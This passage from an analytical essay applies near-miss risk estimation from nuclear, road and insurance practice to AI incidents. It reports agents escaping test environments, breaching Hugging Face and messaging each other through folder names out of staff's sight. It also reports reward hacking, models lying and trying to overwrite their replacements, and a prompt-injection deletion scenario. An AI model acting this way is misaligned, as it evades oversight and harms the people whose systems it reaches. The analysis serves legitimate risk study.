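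For Japan, South Korea and India, events linked to the 2011 Fukushima disaster account for 12.1 of the total rate of 13.5 per 10,000 reactor-years. Three reactors melted down after one tsunami, and the paper notes that people disagree about whether to count them as three accidents. Analysts of AI incidents will face the same choice whenever many copies of a system fail together.

The scoring rule still works for ranking incidents, because an attempt that got past the filter was closer to disaster than one that didn't, but adding the scores together causes problems.

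### Counting each path once

Statisticians have proposed several replacements for the sum, including the Cooke-Goossens, Bier and Abramson estimators. To remove the bias, an estimator has to avoid counting the same path at several stages. The simplest example is to choose one stage in advance, count only the events that reach it, and give each the same average chance of leading to an accident.

| Stage | Average count per year | Chance of an accident from there | Average estimate | Standard deviation |
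|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every attempt | 100 | 0.005 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Attempts that get past the filter | 10 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.16 |
| Attempts that get past both barriers | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.71 |

All three give the right answer on average. If the counts vary at random, counting from an early stage gives a much steadier estimate from year to year, but it relies more on assumed failure rates. Suppose the filter misses 20% of attempts but the analyst believes it misses 10%. The true accident rate is then 1 a year. Counting every attempt still gives 0.5, while counting the attempts that get past the filter gives the correct figure, 20 × 0.05 = 1. I expect the middle row to be the best compromise for many AI systems, because companies can count what their filters miss but seldom know the miss rate in advance.

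Johnson and Rasmuson (1996), in *The US NRC's accident sequence precursor program*, also show that the sum is too high. They propose a Bayesian method that uses data on barriers' successes as well as their failures. For example, if ten attempts get past the filter in a year and the reviewer stops all ten, multiplying the observed frequencies would give an implausible accident rate of zero.

A Bayesian analyst starts with a range of possible failure rates and updates it with evidence. If every failure rate from 0 to 100% seemed equally likely beforehand, ten successes lower the average estimate to 1/12, or 8.3%. At ten cases a year, that gives 0.83 accidents a year. If the reviewer had also missed five of 100 planted test cases, the estimated failure rate would fall to 6/112, or 5.4%, and the accident rate to 0.54 a year. With so few real cases, the estimate depends heavily on the starting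 assumption, and the planted tests provide most of the evidence.

*Precursor-based hierarchical Bayesian approach for rare event frequency estimation* (2013) treats the starting assumption as uncertain too, and demonstrates the method on the Deepwater Horizon oil rig disaster.

It is hard to show which estimator works best because the true accident rate is unknown. *Core damage frequency estimation using accident sequence precursor data*, a paper from Los Alamos National Laboratory, applied the sum and the three named alternatives to reactor events from 1990 to 1993 to find out how much the sum's upward bias matters in practice. The comparison can show only how far the estimators differ from each other. According to the paper, any judgment about bias has to come from theory.

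Simulation avoids this problem because the researcher sets the true accident rate and can compare each estimate with it. *The performance of precursor-based estimators for rare event frequencies* (Bier and Yi, 1995) tested several estimators this way. A good result in simulation applies to real systems only if the simulated barriers fail in the same way as real ones.

### Missing reports and mismatched exposure

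The errors described so far make the estimate too high, missing incidents make it too low, and a mistake about exposure can do either.

The first precursor study put the rate of severe core damage for 1969–1979 at 2.3 per 1,000 reactor-years, according to Sattison. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body, reviewed the study and concluded that this was 30 times too high. According to a 1983 Nuclear Regulatory Commission memo, the review counted reactor-years into 1982 but left out the precursors from the added years, which lowers the rate however safe the reactors were.

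The extra years can't explain most of a thirtyfold difference. The institute also counted repairs made after Three Mile Island and other accidents as reducing the risk, so it was estimating how dangerous reactors were after those repairs rather than how dangerous they had been. The next precursor study, which covered 1980 and 1981, gave an estimate of 1.6 per 10,000 reactor-years, about 14 times lower than the first. The institute's estimate may therefore have been inaccurate for the 1970s but reasonable as a forecast for the 1980s.

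To correct for missing reports, an analyst can divide each incident's score by the chance that an incident of that kind would have entered the log. If *r*ᵢ is that chance, then

λ(*ℓ*) = Σᵢ *p*ᵢ(*ℓ*) / (*r*ᵢ*T*)

An incident that had a one in ten chance of being logged counts as ten similar incidents. Suppose the companies in the invented portfolio were certain to log the shop's outage and had an 80% chance of logging the break-in. The other three incidents did no lasting damage, and the companies may have missed most events like them. The table shows how the yearly probabilities change.

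| Share of harmless incidents in the log | $1 million or more | $10 million or more | $100 million or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Over 99% | 46% | 5.2% |
| 10% | Over 99% | 85% | 9.7% |
| 2% | Over 99% | Over 99% | 29% |

The uncorrected estimate for a $100 million loss was 3.9%. The estimate rises fairly slowly at first because most of it comes from the break-in, which the companies would probably have noticed. At 2%, the three harmless incidents account for most of the estimate, although none of them looked very dangerous.

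An analyst can use the losses already recorded, without waiting for new data, to check how incomplete the reporting could be. If the log catches only 10% of harmless incidents, the corrected formula implies 7.5 losses of at least $1 million over the log's two years. Only one occurred, and companies rarely overlook a loss that large. The chance of seeing one or none when you expect 7.5 is about 0.5%, so either the log catches more than 10% of harmless incidents or the analyst has set the conditional severity probabilities too high. If the log catches 50%, the formula implies 2.7 losses, and seeing one or none would be unsurprising.

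Cottrell and colleagues corrected for missing reports in another way. Plants usually didn't have to report a loss of feedwater, the flow that carries heat away from the reactor, although some plants had more than one such loss a year. The researchers estimated how often these losses happened, multiplied that by an event tree's estimate of the probability of core damage, and added the result to the total. This works for a type of incident that is known to be common and that someone has modelled.

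They also checked how many precursors their screening had missed. They had picked 58 from more than 8,400 reports, and when they rechecked a random 10% of the 1981 reports, they found no others. From this they estimated that they had identified at least 81% of the precursors, which seems optimistic to me. The sample covered only about 5% of the two years' reports, and by the rule of three, finding no others in it is compatible with about 60 missed precursors overall. At 95% confidence, the lower bound would then be 58 out of 118, or 49%. At 50% confidence, it would be near 81%.

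### Paths that nobody scored

Dividing by a reporting rate can't account for a type of incident with no entries, because the result is still zero. The nuclear record has several such gaps. For example, large pipe breaks had never happened, so Cottrell and colleagues' total includes nothing for them.

By May 1980, leaking coolant at the Fort Calhoun plant in Nebraska had corroded several steel studs on the pumps that circulate it. If the damage had spread, it could have caused a large leak. The researchers had no way to estimate the probability of that, so they left the event out of their sum, which had the same effect as setting the probability to zero. Wheatley and colleagues report that the NRC's much more detailed models still did not capture 30% of the significant precursors from 2000 to 2010.

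Analysts can also underestimate the risk from a known path if they forget that its barriers can share a cause of failure, like the two diesel generators, or that the event that started the incident can affect how likely the barriers are to fail. *An application of copulas to accident precursor analysis* (1998) points out that a barrier's probability of failure is generally different in an accident than in normal conditions.

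Wortman, Kee and Kannan (2021), in *Is Core Damage Frequency and Informative Risk Metric?*, describe the problem mathematically. Analysts usually multiply the rate of initiating events by the share of time that the barriers are down. The correct accident rate contains another term, the covariance between the two:

accident rate = (rate of initiating events × share of time barriers are down) + covariance

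Suppose a company's monitoring of its AI agents is down 5% of the time. While it works, agents attempt dangerous actions at a rate of 95 a year. While it is down, the rate rises to 195 a year, perhaps because the same server faults that stop the monitoring also leave agents stuck and looking for workarounds. The average rate is 0.95 × 95 + 0.05 × 195, or 100 a year. The usual calculation gives 100 × 5%, or 5 unmonitored attempts a year, but the real number is 0.05 × 195, or 9.75.

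Wortman and colleagues argue that the usual calculation is generally too optimistic and that regulators should stop relying on it. But under their formula, the calculation is too pessimistic when the covariance is negative, as it would be if a company paused its agents whenever monitoring failed. Their stronger argument is that operating records contain too little data to estimate the covariance. A company that controls its own agents could estimate it better than a reactor operator could, since it can log every attempt and the state of the monitoring at the time.

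### Inferring crashes from close calls

Road safety researchers can estimate accident rates without an event tree. They measure how close each near miss came to a collision, fit a curve to the measurements, and extend the curve to the point of contact. *Use of crash surrogates and exceedance statistics to estimate road safety* proposes a method of this kind that uses the Pareto distribution to estimate the likelihood of a collision once a precursor event has occurred.

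A common measure of closeness is the time between one car leaving a spot and another car reaching it. A gap of zero is a crash. The researcher sets a threshold, say 1.5 seconds, and calls every smaller gap a conflict. Extreme value theory suggests that the amounts by which conflicts cross a strict enough threshold will roughly follow a *generalised Pareto distribution*. If *u* is the distance from the threshold to contact, then

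Pr(crash | conflict) = (1 + *ku*/*s*)^(−1/*k*)

Here the scale *s* reflects how far conflicts typically go past the threshold, and the shape *k* controls how quickly conflicts become rarer as they get more extreme. When *k* is zero, the formula becomes e^(−*u*/*s*). When *k* is negative, no conflict can pass a certain limit, and the formula gives zero if contact lies beyond it. The expected number of crashes is this probability multiplied by the number of conflicts.

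The answer is extremely sensitive to *k*. Suppose cameras at a junction record 200 conflicts in a month, which are on average 0.2 seconds inside the threshold. The table compares three curves that match this average.

| Shape *k* | Conflicts under 1 second | Conflicts under half a second | Expected crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 15 | 0.5 | One in 39 years |
| 0 | 16 | 1.3 | 1.3 a year |
| 0.1 | 17 | 2.4 | 5.6 a year |

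Researchers could not distinguish these curves with a month of video, yet the highest crash rate is about 200 times the lowest. The difference in the half-second column becomes clear after a few years of filming. Researchers can also pool data from several junctions if they assume that *k* is the same at all of them.

More data would not fix a wrong assumption about how crashes happen. The method treats a crash as a close call in which the gap shrank to zero. That is plausible if both happen because drivers misjudge a gap by a fraction of a second. But if most close calls involve attentive drivers who leave little margin, and most crashes involve drivers who never saw the other car, then the close calls are evidence about different drivers from the ones who crash. New road markings could then halve the number of close calls without changing the number of crashes. A researcher can test the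 assumption by checking whether junctions with higher estimates also have more crashes.

For AI incidents, it is often unclear what to measure. Harm doesn't begin a fixed number of hours into an intrusion, so the time until someone cuts off the agent, a little over two days in Hugging Face's case, may be a poor measure. If the agent is looking for a password, finding it may turn a harmless intrusion into a serious one within minutes. The method seems better suited to harms that build up gradually, such as the money an agent sends out before a bank stops it. Even then, someone has to show that the small losses and the huge ones have the same causes.

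### Borrowing a distribution from an older technology

When there are too few AI incidents to fit a curve, an analyst can start from one already fitted to a similar hazard. *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk* (Perrier, 2025) calls such curves "lookalike distributions" and illustrates them with a delivery business that uses AI to forecast demand, pick goods in a warehouse and deliver them.

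For the warehouse, the analyst might take the distribution of problems with ordinary robots and add a small probability ε of something much worse:

*F*(AI) = (1 − ε) × *F*(ordinary robots) + ε × *F*(extreme failures)

The extreme failures follow a generalised Pareto distribution with a positive *k*, so the probability of very large losses falls slowly as their size increases. The analyst models the other stages in the same way and links them, because a bad forecast can cause problems in the warehouse. The link can be, for example, a *copula*, a function that joins separate distributions into a joint one. Simulating the business many times then gives an exceedance curve and measures that banks and insurers already use, such as the average loss in the worst 1% of cases.

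The inputs are data on an older technology, a model of how the stages depend on each other, and experts' choices of ε and *k*. ε and *k* determine the tail. If AI robots have 1,000 failures a year and ε is 0.1%, there is one extreme failure a year. If the scale of the extreme losses is $1 million and *k* is 0.5, a loss above $100 million happens about once every 2,600 years. If *k* is 1, it happens about once every 100 years, and the average extreme loss is infinite. I doubt any expert on warehouse robots could say which value of *k* is closer to the truth.

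Perrier recommends refitting the curve as AI data arrive. The alternative version of the method starts with the old distribution unchanged, re-estimates its parameters from the new data, and uses standard tests to check whether it still fits. This should work well for ordinary failures. But if only 0.1% of failures are extreme (ε = 0.1%), we would need about 3,000 failures for a 95% chance of seeing even one extreme failure, and many more to estimate *k*.

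The tests may not detect the problem either. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, one of the two Perrier suggests, measures the largest vertical gap between two cumulative distribution curves. Adding extreme failures with a probability of 0.1% can move the curve by at most 0.1 percentage points, and the test would need nearly two million failures to detect a gap that small. The other, the Anderson-Darling test, gives more weight to the tails but can't test a tail with no data in it.

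Borrowed distributions are probably more useful for comparisons. Perrier partly aims to model the same business with and without AI and see which stages become riskier. If both versions share the same questionable assumptions about delivery vans, some of the errors will cancel out.

### Pricing catastrophes that have not happened

Older technologies are no help in estimating the risk of a catastrophe that only AI could cause. For such cases, Carpenter and colleagues propose "dark speculation", in which one group writes scenarios and insurance underwriters estimate their probability and cost.

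One process for estimating tail risk divides catastrophes into those that have happened, those that someone has imagined, and those that "God alone knows". Each round moves a scenario from the third group to the second. The agency running the process multiplies the yearly rate of each type of catastrophe in the first two groups by its average loss, then adds up the products. The total is the "process-knowable risk estimate", the expected yearly loss from everything people have seen or thought of so far.

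An average loss isn't enough to draw an exceedance curve. A catastrophe with an average loss of $10 billion might always cost about $10 billion, or it might cost $1 billion nine times out of ten and $91 billion the tenth time. These two possibilities have very different tails. Underwriters could fix this fairly easily by giving a probability for each of several loss levels, as in the invented portfolio.

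Overlapping scenarios are harder to deal with. In one of Carpenter and colleagues' examples, a terrorist uses AI to make a nerve agent and spreads it on the New York subway. Suppose the agency writes ten versions of this attack, with different cities and poisons, and underwriters give each a yearly probability of 0.1%. If these are ten separate dangers, their combined probability is about 1% a year. But if the underwriters were estimating the probability of any chemical attack that used AI each time, the total is still 0.1%, and adding the ten estimates counts one danger ten times. This resembles the double counting of nuclear precursors, but there is no record of barriers and failure rates from which to estimate the size of the error. Carpenter and colleagues note that events must not overlap if their probabilities are to be added, but someone still has to decide where one scenario ends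 and the next begins.

The underwriters' probabilities are also still judgments, even though the work is split between two groups. The split gives little protection against bias when writers and underwriters have read the same alarming articles, or when both assume that nothing very bad will happen.

The model supports starting early. Other people will gradually think of some of the same scenarios without any formal process, so the earliest rounds add the most. The estimate always leaves out catastrophes that nobody has imagined, and Carpenter and colleagues warn that an analyst who has worked through many scenarios may become overconfident and underestimate what is left.

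## What changes when the hazard is an AI system

Storms and reactors change slowly, so past events are a fair guide to next year's risk. AI systems change within months and run in many identical copies. They and the people around them adapt to what happened last time, and there is no agreed model of how they fail. Each of these differences distorts estimates based on past failures, and analysts can correct for some better than others.

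### Incidents from retired models

When analysts add up near misses and divide by the exposure, they assume that the same hazard produced every event in the log. This assumption quickly fails for AI. OpenAI has locked away the research model that led the attack on Hugging Face. Within weeks, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, the company had preliminary evidence that its upcoming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" threshold for cyber capabilities in its safety rules. People want to know about the new model, but an estimate based on the July logs describes the retired one.

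A newer model can be more dangerous even if it causes fewer incidents. Suppose an old model attempts something dangerous in one task in 1,000, and 1% of the attempts get past every barrier. Its successor makes an attempt in one task in 5,000, but 10% of those get through. The number of attempts falls by 80%, while the rate of serious harm doubles, from one in 100,000 tasks to one in 50,000.

Giving old incidents less weight helps a little because the estimate then reflects recent models better, but it also leaves much less data. If the analyst halves the weight of both incidents and exposure for every six months of age, three years of steady use count as about eight and a half months.

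Analysts may also try the perturbation "same incident, more capable model". They keep the conditions of July 2026, replace the research model with a stronger one, and ask how far the agents would have got. The Diablo wind that drove the 1991 fire really could have lasted another half-day, but nothing that was still open on July 12 would have turned OpenAI's research model into a stronger one, so the answer can't show how close that incident came to disaster. It is useful only as a forecast:

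Pr(severe harm next year) = Pr(a similar situation arises) × Pr(the new model makes the attempt) × Pr(next year's barriers fail against it)

In a reanalysis of what happened in July 2026, the first factor is 1 because the situation did arise, but in a forecast it depends on decisions that companies have not yet made. The barriers also change. Hugging Face has improved its alerts and OpenAI is isolating its tests more strictly, so an analyst who assumes that a 2027 model would face the defences of July 2026 will probably overstate the danger.

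One real event came close to testing the perturbation. The agents that reused their predecessors' leftover material on July 19 ran on a model from the same family as Astra, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). But the earlier agents had already done much of the work, so the event is weak evidence of how much further a stronger model would get by itself.

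Capability tests can supply some of the missing numbers before a model is widely used. *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (Barry, 2026) reports that expert assessments and cyber benchmarks had led the research group Epoch AI to expect that leading models could carry out this kind of attack. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to turn test results into branch probabilities. Researchers show cybersecurity experts increasingly hard tasks that a model can solve, and ask how likely an attacker with such a model would be to complete a particular step.

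These methods estimate what a model can do. An analyst can replay old incidents on the new model to find out whether it will try to do it. Both kinds of estimate need frequent revision. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, report on a workshop of 22 experts, who generally agreed that new evidence, such as the release of a much more capable model, should prompt an update regardless of any schedule.

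### One flaw in a thousand copies

Suppose 1,000 companies use the same AI agent, and each has a 1% chance per year of a failure that costs $1 million. The expected loss is $10 million a year whether the companies fail independently or all fail at once because of a single flaw, but the exceedance curves are very different in the two cases.

| Loss of at least | Yearly probability, independent failures | Yearly probability, one shared failure |
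|---|---|---|
| $1 million | Over 99.9% | 1% |
| $10 million | 54% | 1% |
| $20 million | 0.3% | 1% |
| $1 billion | Practically zero | 1% |

If failures are independent, an insurer pays for about ten failures a year, but if they come from a shared flaw, it pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $1 billion in the remaining year.

A shared flaw also makes a clean record look much more reassuring than it is. There is a 90% chance that ten years will pass without a failure. If that happens, the companies will have 10,000 failure-free deployment-years, and the rule of three will give an upper bound of 0.03% a year, although the true figure is 1%. That bound is too low because it treats every copy as an independent trial. The copies all fail together or not at all, so the record contains only ten independent trials, and the correct upper bound is 26% a year.

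Real systems probably fall somewhere in between. If a tenth of the 1% comes from a shared flaw, the expected loss is still $10 million, and the chance of a billion-dollar loss is 0.1% a year. A few years of data would look the same as if failures were fully independent.

AI agents can also pass on what they discover. Suppose each of 1,200 agents has a 0.1% chance of finding a way out of its test environment, which makes the chance that at least one succeeds 70%. If the agents can communicate, all 1,200 may then get out, whereas otherwise the others stay inside. In OpenAI's tests, communication often began when one agent left a note in a shared system, usually as a reminder to itself, and other agents found it. The company believes this behaviour came from training in which agents were supposed to work together.

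For each near miss, the analyst should ask how many other copies could have failed in the same way on the same day. Touzet and colleagues suggest using copulas to model correlated failures across agents, but there is little data for choosing one. It is simpler to calculate the tail twice, once assuming that copies fail independently and once assuming complete dependence, and to report both results.

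Developers can also reduce the worst losses by releasing updates in stages. If a developer sends an update to ten companies first and a flaw shows up there, the loss is $10 million instead of $1 billion. This works for flaws that appear quickly, but not for flaws triggered only by a rare date or an attacker's signal.

### When people and models adapt

In 2010 a gas pipeline exploded in San Bruno, California, after maintenance work cut the power to its control system. Engineers had programmed a valve to open if that happened, and the surge of gas burst the pipe. Woo imagines the same events, but with a cyber criminal cutting the power on purpose. Woo does the same with the 2005 explosion at the Buncefield fuel depot in England, where a gauge failed and a storage tank overflowed. The possibility of sabotage makes such failures more likely than they would be from accidents alone.

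The probability of sabotage depends on whether anyone has a motive and how good the defences are:

Pr(sabotage) = Pr(someone tries) × Pr(the defences fail | someone tries)

Motive affects severity too, because an attacker can choose the worst moment. Suppose a gauge fails by accident once in 100 years, and the tank is nearly full 5% of the time. Accidental overflows then happen about once in 2,000 years. A saboteur would wait until the tank was nearly full. If one attack succeeded every 500 years, sabotage would cause four times as many overflows as accidents, even though accidental gauge failures were five times as common as attacks.

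In the deliberate version of the William Baude lecture notes case, an attacker hides an instruction in a file, and the instruction makes Claude delete everything it can reach. Hardly anyone has a motive to destroy a professor's notes, so this possibility adds almost nothing to the risk. An attack on a hospital's patient records would be much more likely, even if the technical flaw were identical, because criminals could demand a ransom.

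Attackers also learn from their failures. In an example from Touzet and colleagues, an attacker fails 100 times to get past an AI system that detects phishing, and uses those failures to design the next attempt. If every attempt had an independent 0.1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts would be about 10%. If the chance per attempt started at 0.1% and rose by 0.1 percentage points each time, the chance of at least one success would be over 99%.

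Defenders also learn from near misses, so an estimate based on one can go out of date. Airports have restricted liquids since the 2006 plot against transatlantic aircraft. Woo's estimate of an 8% chance of success applies to the plot in 2006, and the same plan would face different odds today.

An AI model can change as a result of its own failures. OpenAI found that agents in one training run increasingly probed and exploited parts of their environment, and that some received rewards after doing so. If a developer overlooks such a failure, training can make the next one more likely. If the developer notices and penalises it, the behaviour should become rarer, but the model may learn to avoid only the versions the developer can detect.

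Analysts can partly address this with separate event trees for accidents and attacks. Friendly hackers can measure how often the defences fail, and intelligence reports give some idea of how often criminals try. Jackson and colleagues also discuss building the reactions of attackers and defenders into the risk model, but this adds many uncertain parameters. Analysts could instead keep the model simple and update it often, but workshop participants feared that the field has too few resources to keep up.

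### No equivalent of the reactor's event trees

Nuclear analysts can place a stuck valve in an event tree because engineers designed the reactor and know what each part does. Developers create a language model's behaviour by fitting billions of numbers to data rather than designing it part by part. As Touzet and colleagues point out, this leaves them without a complete blueprint of the system's internal logic.

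The same paper sketches an event tree for AI. It starts when a developer releases, without sufficient safeguards, a model that can write highly convincing phishing messages. The tree then branches on whether someone adapts the model for attacks, whether existing defences detect the new method, and whether the attackers compromise critical infrastructure. The structure is sensible, but the probabilities are much harder to find than those for a diesel generator. "Existing defences" covers thousands of organisations with different staff and software, and there is no test record from which to calculate a failure rate for all of them.

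Agents can also find paths that nobody thought to include in an event tree. An engineer drawing one for OpenAI's test environment in early 2026 would probably have included a failure of the block on internet access. The engineer would have been much less likely to include agents sending each other messages in the names of folders on a server meant for installing software, as they did in July.

Jackson and colleagues also found no consensus on which kind of model, such as an event tree, fault tree or Bayesian network, suits a given class of AI risk, so two teams that study the same scenario may produce results that are hard to compare. Standard Bayesian networks can't contain loops, which makes them poorly suited to modelling attackers and defenders who keep reacting to each other.

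Most current risk models assume that their parameters are independent. Jackson and colleagues think this is rarely justified, since an AI model that is good at writing malware is probably also good at evading detection. Suppose an attack has five steps, and half of all AI models can do each one. About 3% of models can complete the attack if the abilities are independent, but 50% can if the same half can do every step. Measuring the dependence takes a lot of data, though, because five parameters have ten pairs and ten parameters have 45.

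It is also hard to tell whether a fix has worked. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue for halting frontier AI development, make this point in *Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. After a fire killed the crew of Apollo 1 in 1967, NASA's engineers identified the probable cause, a worn wire near a leaking coolant line, and could correct it. Yudkowsky and Soares contend that AI companies instead retrain a model until the bad behaviour is rare, without finding out exactly what went wrong.

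OpenAI's investigation of the July attack went further than this comparison suggests. It identified four patterns of behaviour, including cheating for rewards and persistence on tasks that seemed impossible, and looked for their origins in training. But OpenAI concluded only that rewarding such behaviour in training "may have contributed". An analyst still can't tell whether the company has ruled out a disaster by this route or only made one less likely.

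One partial solution is to model the barriers outside the AI system, such as permissions, backups and network links, which engineers do understand. Workshop participants also favoured several risk models with different structures. If the models give different estimates of yearly damage but rank the same safeguard as the most useful, a company can still decide what to fix first. The probability of disaster remains uncertain, though, and many current methods may give only a lower bound because they cover a fraction of possible scenarios.

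### Would small failures come first?

Reanalysing near misses can't reveal much about a kind of disaster that isn't preceded by any. The main dispute about using the method for AI is whether informative small failures would come before the largest AI disasters.

In *Foom Liability* (2023), the economist Robin Hanson considers a scenario in which an AI system rapidly improves itself, its values change, and it escapes its owners' control before they act. Because this scenario is so specific, he thinks near misses would probably far outnumber catastrophes of this kind. For example, a system might try to hide its plans and fail.

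The number of near misses depends on how likely each part of the scenario is. If a catastrophe requires *n* independent conditions, and each holds with probability *q*, the expected number of cases that fall short by exactly one condition, for every catastrophe, is

*n*(1 − *q*)/*q*

With eight conditions, this gives eight near misses per catastrophe if *q* is 50%, fewer than one if *q* is 90%, and only one for every 12 catastrophes if *q* is 99%. Hanson's argument is therefore strong if each step is difficult for an AI system, but weak if one ability, such as very high intelligence, makes every step almost certain.

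Hanson proposes that AI owners pay higher damages the closer a harm came to catastrophe. The damages would be (*M* + *H*) × *F*ᴺ, where *H* is the harm to victims, *M* and *F* are constants set by policy, and *N* is how many of eight danger signs, such as intentional deception, contributed to the harm. If *M* and *H* are both $1 million and *F* is 2, the owner owes $4 million for one sign and $128 million for six. LawAI, a legal research organisation, similarly proposes punitive damages for small harms that could easily have become uninsurable catastrophes. Neither proposal would do much to prevent a disaster that happens without earlier near misses.

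Gradual progress would also make warnings more likely, since weaker models would try things and fail before stronger ones succeeded. Fortune's *OpenAI ex-policy lead Brundage accuses the company of rewriting its AI safety* (2025) reports that OpenAI described progress towards human-level AI as continuous and said it would refine its safety measures by learning from each release.

Yudkowsky and Soares think the most dangerous systems would not make a clumsy attempt that people could stop. "Superintelligences don't give warning shots", they write. A more patient system leaves fewer near misses. One that acts whenever it has a 1% chance of success will fail, on average, 99 times for every success, while one that waits until its chance is 99% will fail only once for every 99 successes.

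A jump in capability could remove the warnings even if the system were not acting strategically. *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk* (Perrier, 2025) analyses a simple model in which losses stay at zero until some property of an AI system, perhaps the computing power used to train it, passes a critical value. Losses can become extremely large above that value, but an analyst with data only from below it would see none.

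Perrier does not specify which property of a real AI system would have such a threshold. In the paper's main example, the harmful state grows with the square root of the distance past the threshold. It starts small but grows so steeply that small losses would be rare. If every distance up to some maximum is equally likely and the loss is proportional to the size of the harmful state, only 1% of crossings cause less than a tenth of the largest loss.

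Even when a hazard has warning signs, they may not leave enough time to respond. Woo cautions against relying on a precursor simply because one has always preceded the event, citing Mount St. Helens. Earthquakes under the volcano had intensified for a few weeks in 1980. On May 18, a larger one set off a landslide, which suddenly reduced the pressure on the magma and caused an enormous sideways blast.

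The Hugging Face incident is good evidence that current systems produce warnings. OpenAI dates the first note on the agents' improvised message board to May 12, two months before the break-in, and concedes that some early signals could have led to an earlier response. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that Anthropic then found its own models had breached real systems during evaluations. OpenAI acted on the warning by pausing some of its training for two weeks and putting its largest planned training run of that type on hold.

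But the agents in July crashed a server and left messages where staff could find them, so their behaviour is weak evidence about a system that patiently and carefully hides its intentions. Yudkowsky and Soares cite earlier cases in which AI models pretended to share their developers' aims, lied, and tried to overwrite the model that was due to replace them. These cases show some of the skills a system would need to conceal a near miss. Researchers caught these deceptions, often in artificial tests, but nobody can tell from them how many others were missed.

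The evidence on sudden jumps is also mixed. Barry's account suggests that the cyber abilities behind the July attack did not surprise people who followed the tests. But OpenAI had signs of a possible "Critical" model only weeks later, which left little time to learn from the incident.

Scott Alexander's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* (2026) takes a middle position. Alexander thinks that incidents with current models will give people "a few extra chances", but that a real superintelligence would try not to provide a suitable warning. He disagrees with the economist Tyler Cowen, who found the mildness of this first case reassuring, and points out that the outer edge of a hurricane may bring only light rain.

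If some disasters would have no near misses, an estimate based on near misses covers only part of the risk. Even if the estimate is correct for the disasters that do have them, the true rate is 1.25 times the estimate if a fifth of all disasters would come without near misses, and five times the estimate if four-fifths would. Analysts can't tell from the incident log which fraction is closer to the truth.

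A fall in the number of detected near misses is also ambiguous, because models may have become safer or better at hiding. Developers can investigate this by planting attempts at concealment and counting how many their monitors catch. Suppose the monitors catch 90% of planted attempts one year and 45% the next, while the number of real attempts they detect falls from 90 to 45. If they catch real and planted attempts equally often, there were 100 real attempts in both years, and the models were no safer. This check is limited because people design the planted attempts, and a capable model may hide in ways they haven't thought of.

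## Testing the estimates against later incidents

The most direct way to check an estimate made from near misses is to compare it with later incidents. But saying that the method works can mean three different things, and each needs its own test.

| Claim | Test |
|---|---|
| The analysis names the kinds of disaster that follow | Write down all the scenarios beforehand, then count the ones that come true, the ones that don't, and the disasters nobody listed |
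| It ranks precursors correctly | Check whether disasters come more often from the types of incident at the top of the ranking |
| Its rates are calibrated | Compare the predicted number of disasters with the number that happen |

An analyst can rank incidents perfectly even if every probability is ten times too high. Giving every incident the same average probability may produce well-calibrated estimates, but it doesn't show which incidents were more dangerous.

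Analysts cannot check a conditional severity probability against the incident it describes, because that incident has already ended mildly. They could test the 3.2% in the Hugging Face example only by assigning such probabilities to many similar incidents and tracking how later ones ended.

### Cases chosen after the disaster

Woo's main evidence is a set of disasters that each followed a near miss. Woo argues that a counterfactual analysis of Hurricanes Georges in 1998 and Ivan in 2004 would have helped insurers anticipate Hurricane Katrina, which flooded New Orleans in August 2005. Ivan was moving towards the city with 140 mph winds before it turned away. Lloyd's adds that a loss like Katrina's was an extreme but possible outcome of Ivan.

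"What If Hurricane Ivan Had Not Missed New Orleans?", a 2004 *Natural Hazards Observer* article cited by Woo, gave this warning before Katrina. That makes it better evidence than Woo's reconstruction, which was written afterwards. But the city still flooded, so a correct scenario helps only if somebody acts on it.

The Thai floods of 2011 cost insurers almost $15 billion. Woo points out that the rain had been about as heavy in 1995, when two dams held back much of the water. In 2011 the government had kept the reservoirs high, so they were full by late September, and the tides were very high in mid-October. Adding full reservoirs and very high tides to the 1995 flood produces a disaster like the one in 2011. But an analyst working in 1996 would have had dozens of other circumstances to change and no way of knowing that these two would matter.

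COVID-19 is a stronger case because the scenario had been published two years earlier. The 2017 Lloyd's report described "MERS+", a more contagious form of the coronavirus that causes Middle East respiratory syndrome. Woo and Johnson claim that the world would have been better prepared if people had considered such a scenario in 2015. *Downward counterfactual analysis of multi-risk cascades* contrasts this scenario with British planning, which covered an influenza pandemic but overlooked coronaviruses.

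Lloyd's gave MERS+ no probability and no date. In its scenario, the virus came from camels in the Middle East and spread with refugees and possibly terrorists. COVID-19 came from a different coronavirus, first appeared in China and spread mostly with ordinary travellers. If any coronavirus pandemic counts as a match, the scenario was right, but it was not very unusual, because the World Health Organization's 2015 list of diseases in urgent need of research already included MERS and SARS.

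The multi-risk paper uses an even looser standard for a match. In 2018 Woo and a colleague studied how the 1999 Kocaeli earthquake could have ruptured more of Turkey's North Anatolian Fault and struck Istanbul. In February 2023 an earthquake on the East Anatolian Fault killed tens of thousands of people in southeastern Turkey. The paper links the 2018 study to the 2023 earthquake because "a similar counterfactual argument" applies to both faults. By this standard, a large earthquake on almost any long fault would have counted as a match.

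### The missing false alarms

These cases can't show how accurate the method is, because Woo mostly started from a disaster and looked back for a near miss. Suppose that 100 cities have a near miss and that five of them suffer a disaster in the next ten years. Studying only those five wouldn't show whether a near miss signals higher risk, because that depends on how many cities without one also suffer a disaster. If 45 of 900 other cities do, the rate is 5% in both groups, and a near miss doesn't signal higher risk. If only nine do, the rate is five times as high among cities that had a near miss.

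To tell these possibilities apart, someone would have to count the near misses that no disaster followed, the disasters that no near miss preceded, and the scenarios that never came true. The Lloyd's report would be a good place to start. Besides MERS+, it has seven stress-test scenarios, from a New Zealand earthquake to a global cyberattack, and many shorter what-ifs.

A large enough collection of scenarios will almost always include at least one that comes true, even if the people who wrote them had no special insight. If 100 independent scenarios each have a 3% chance of coming true within ten years, the chance that at least one does is 95%.

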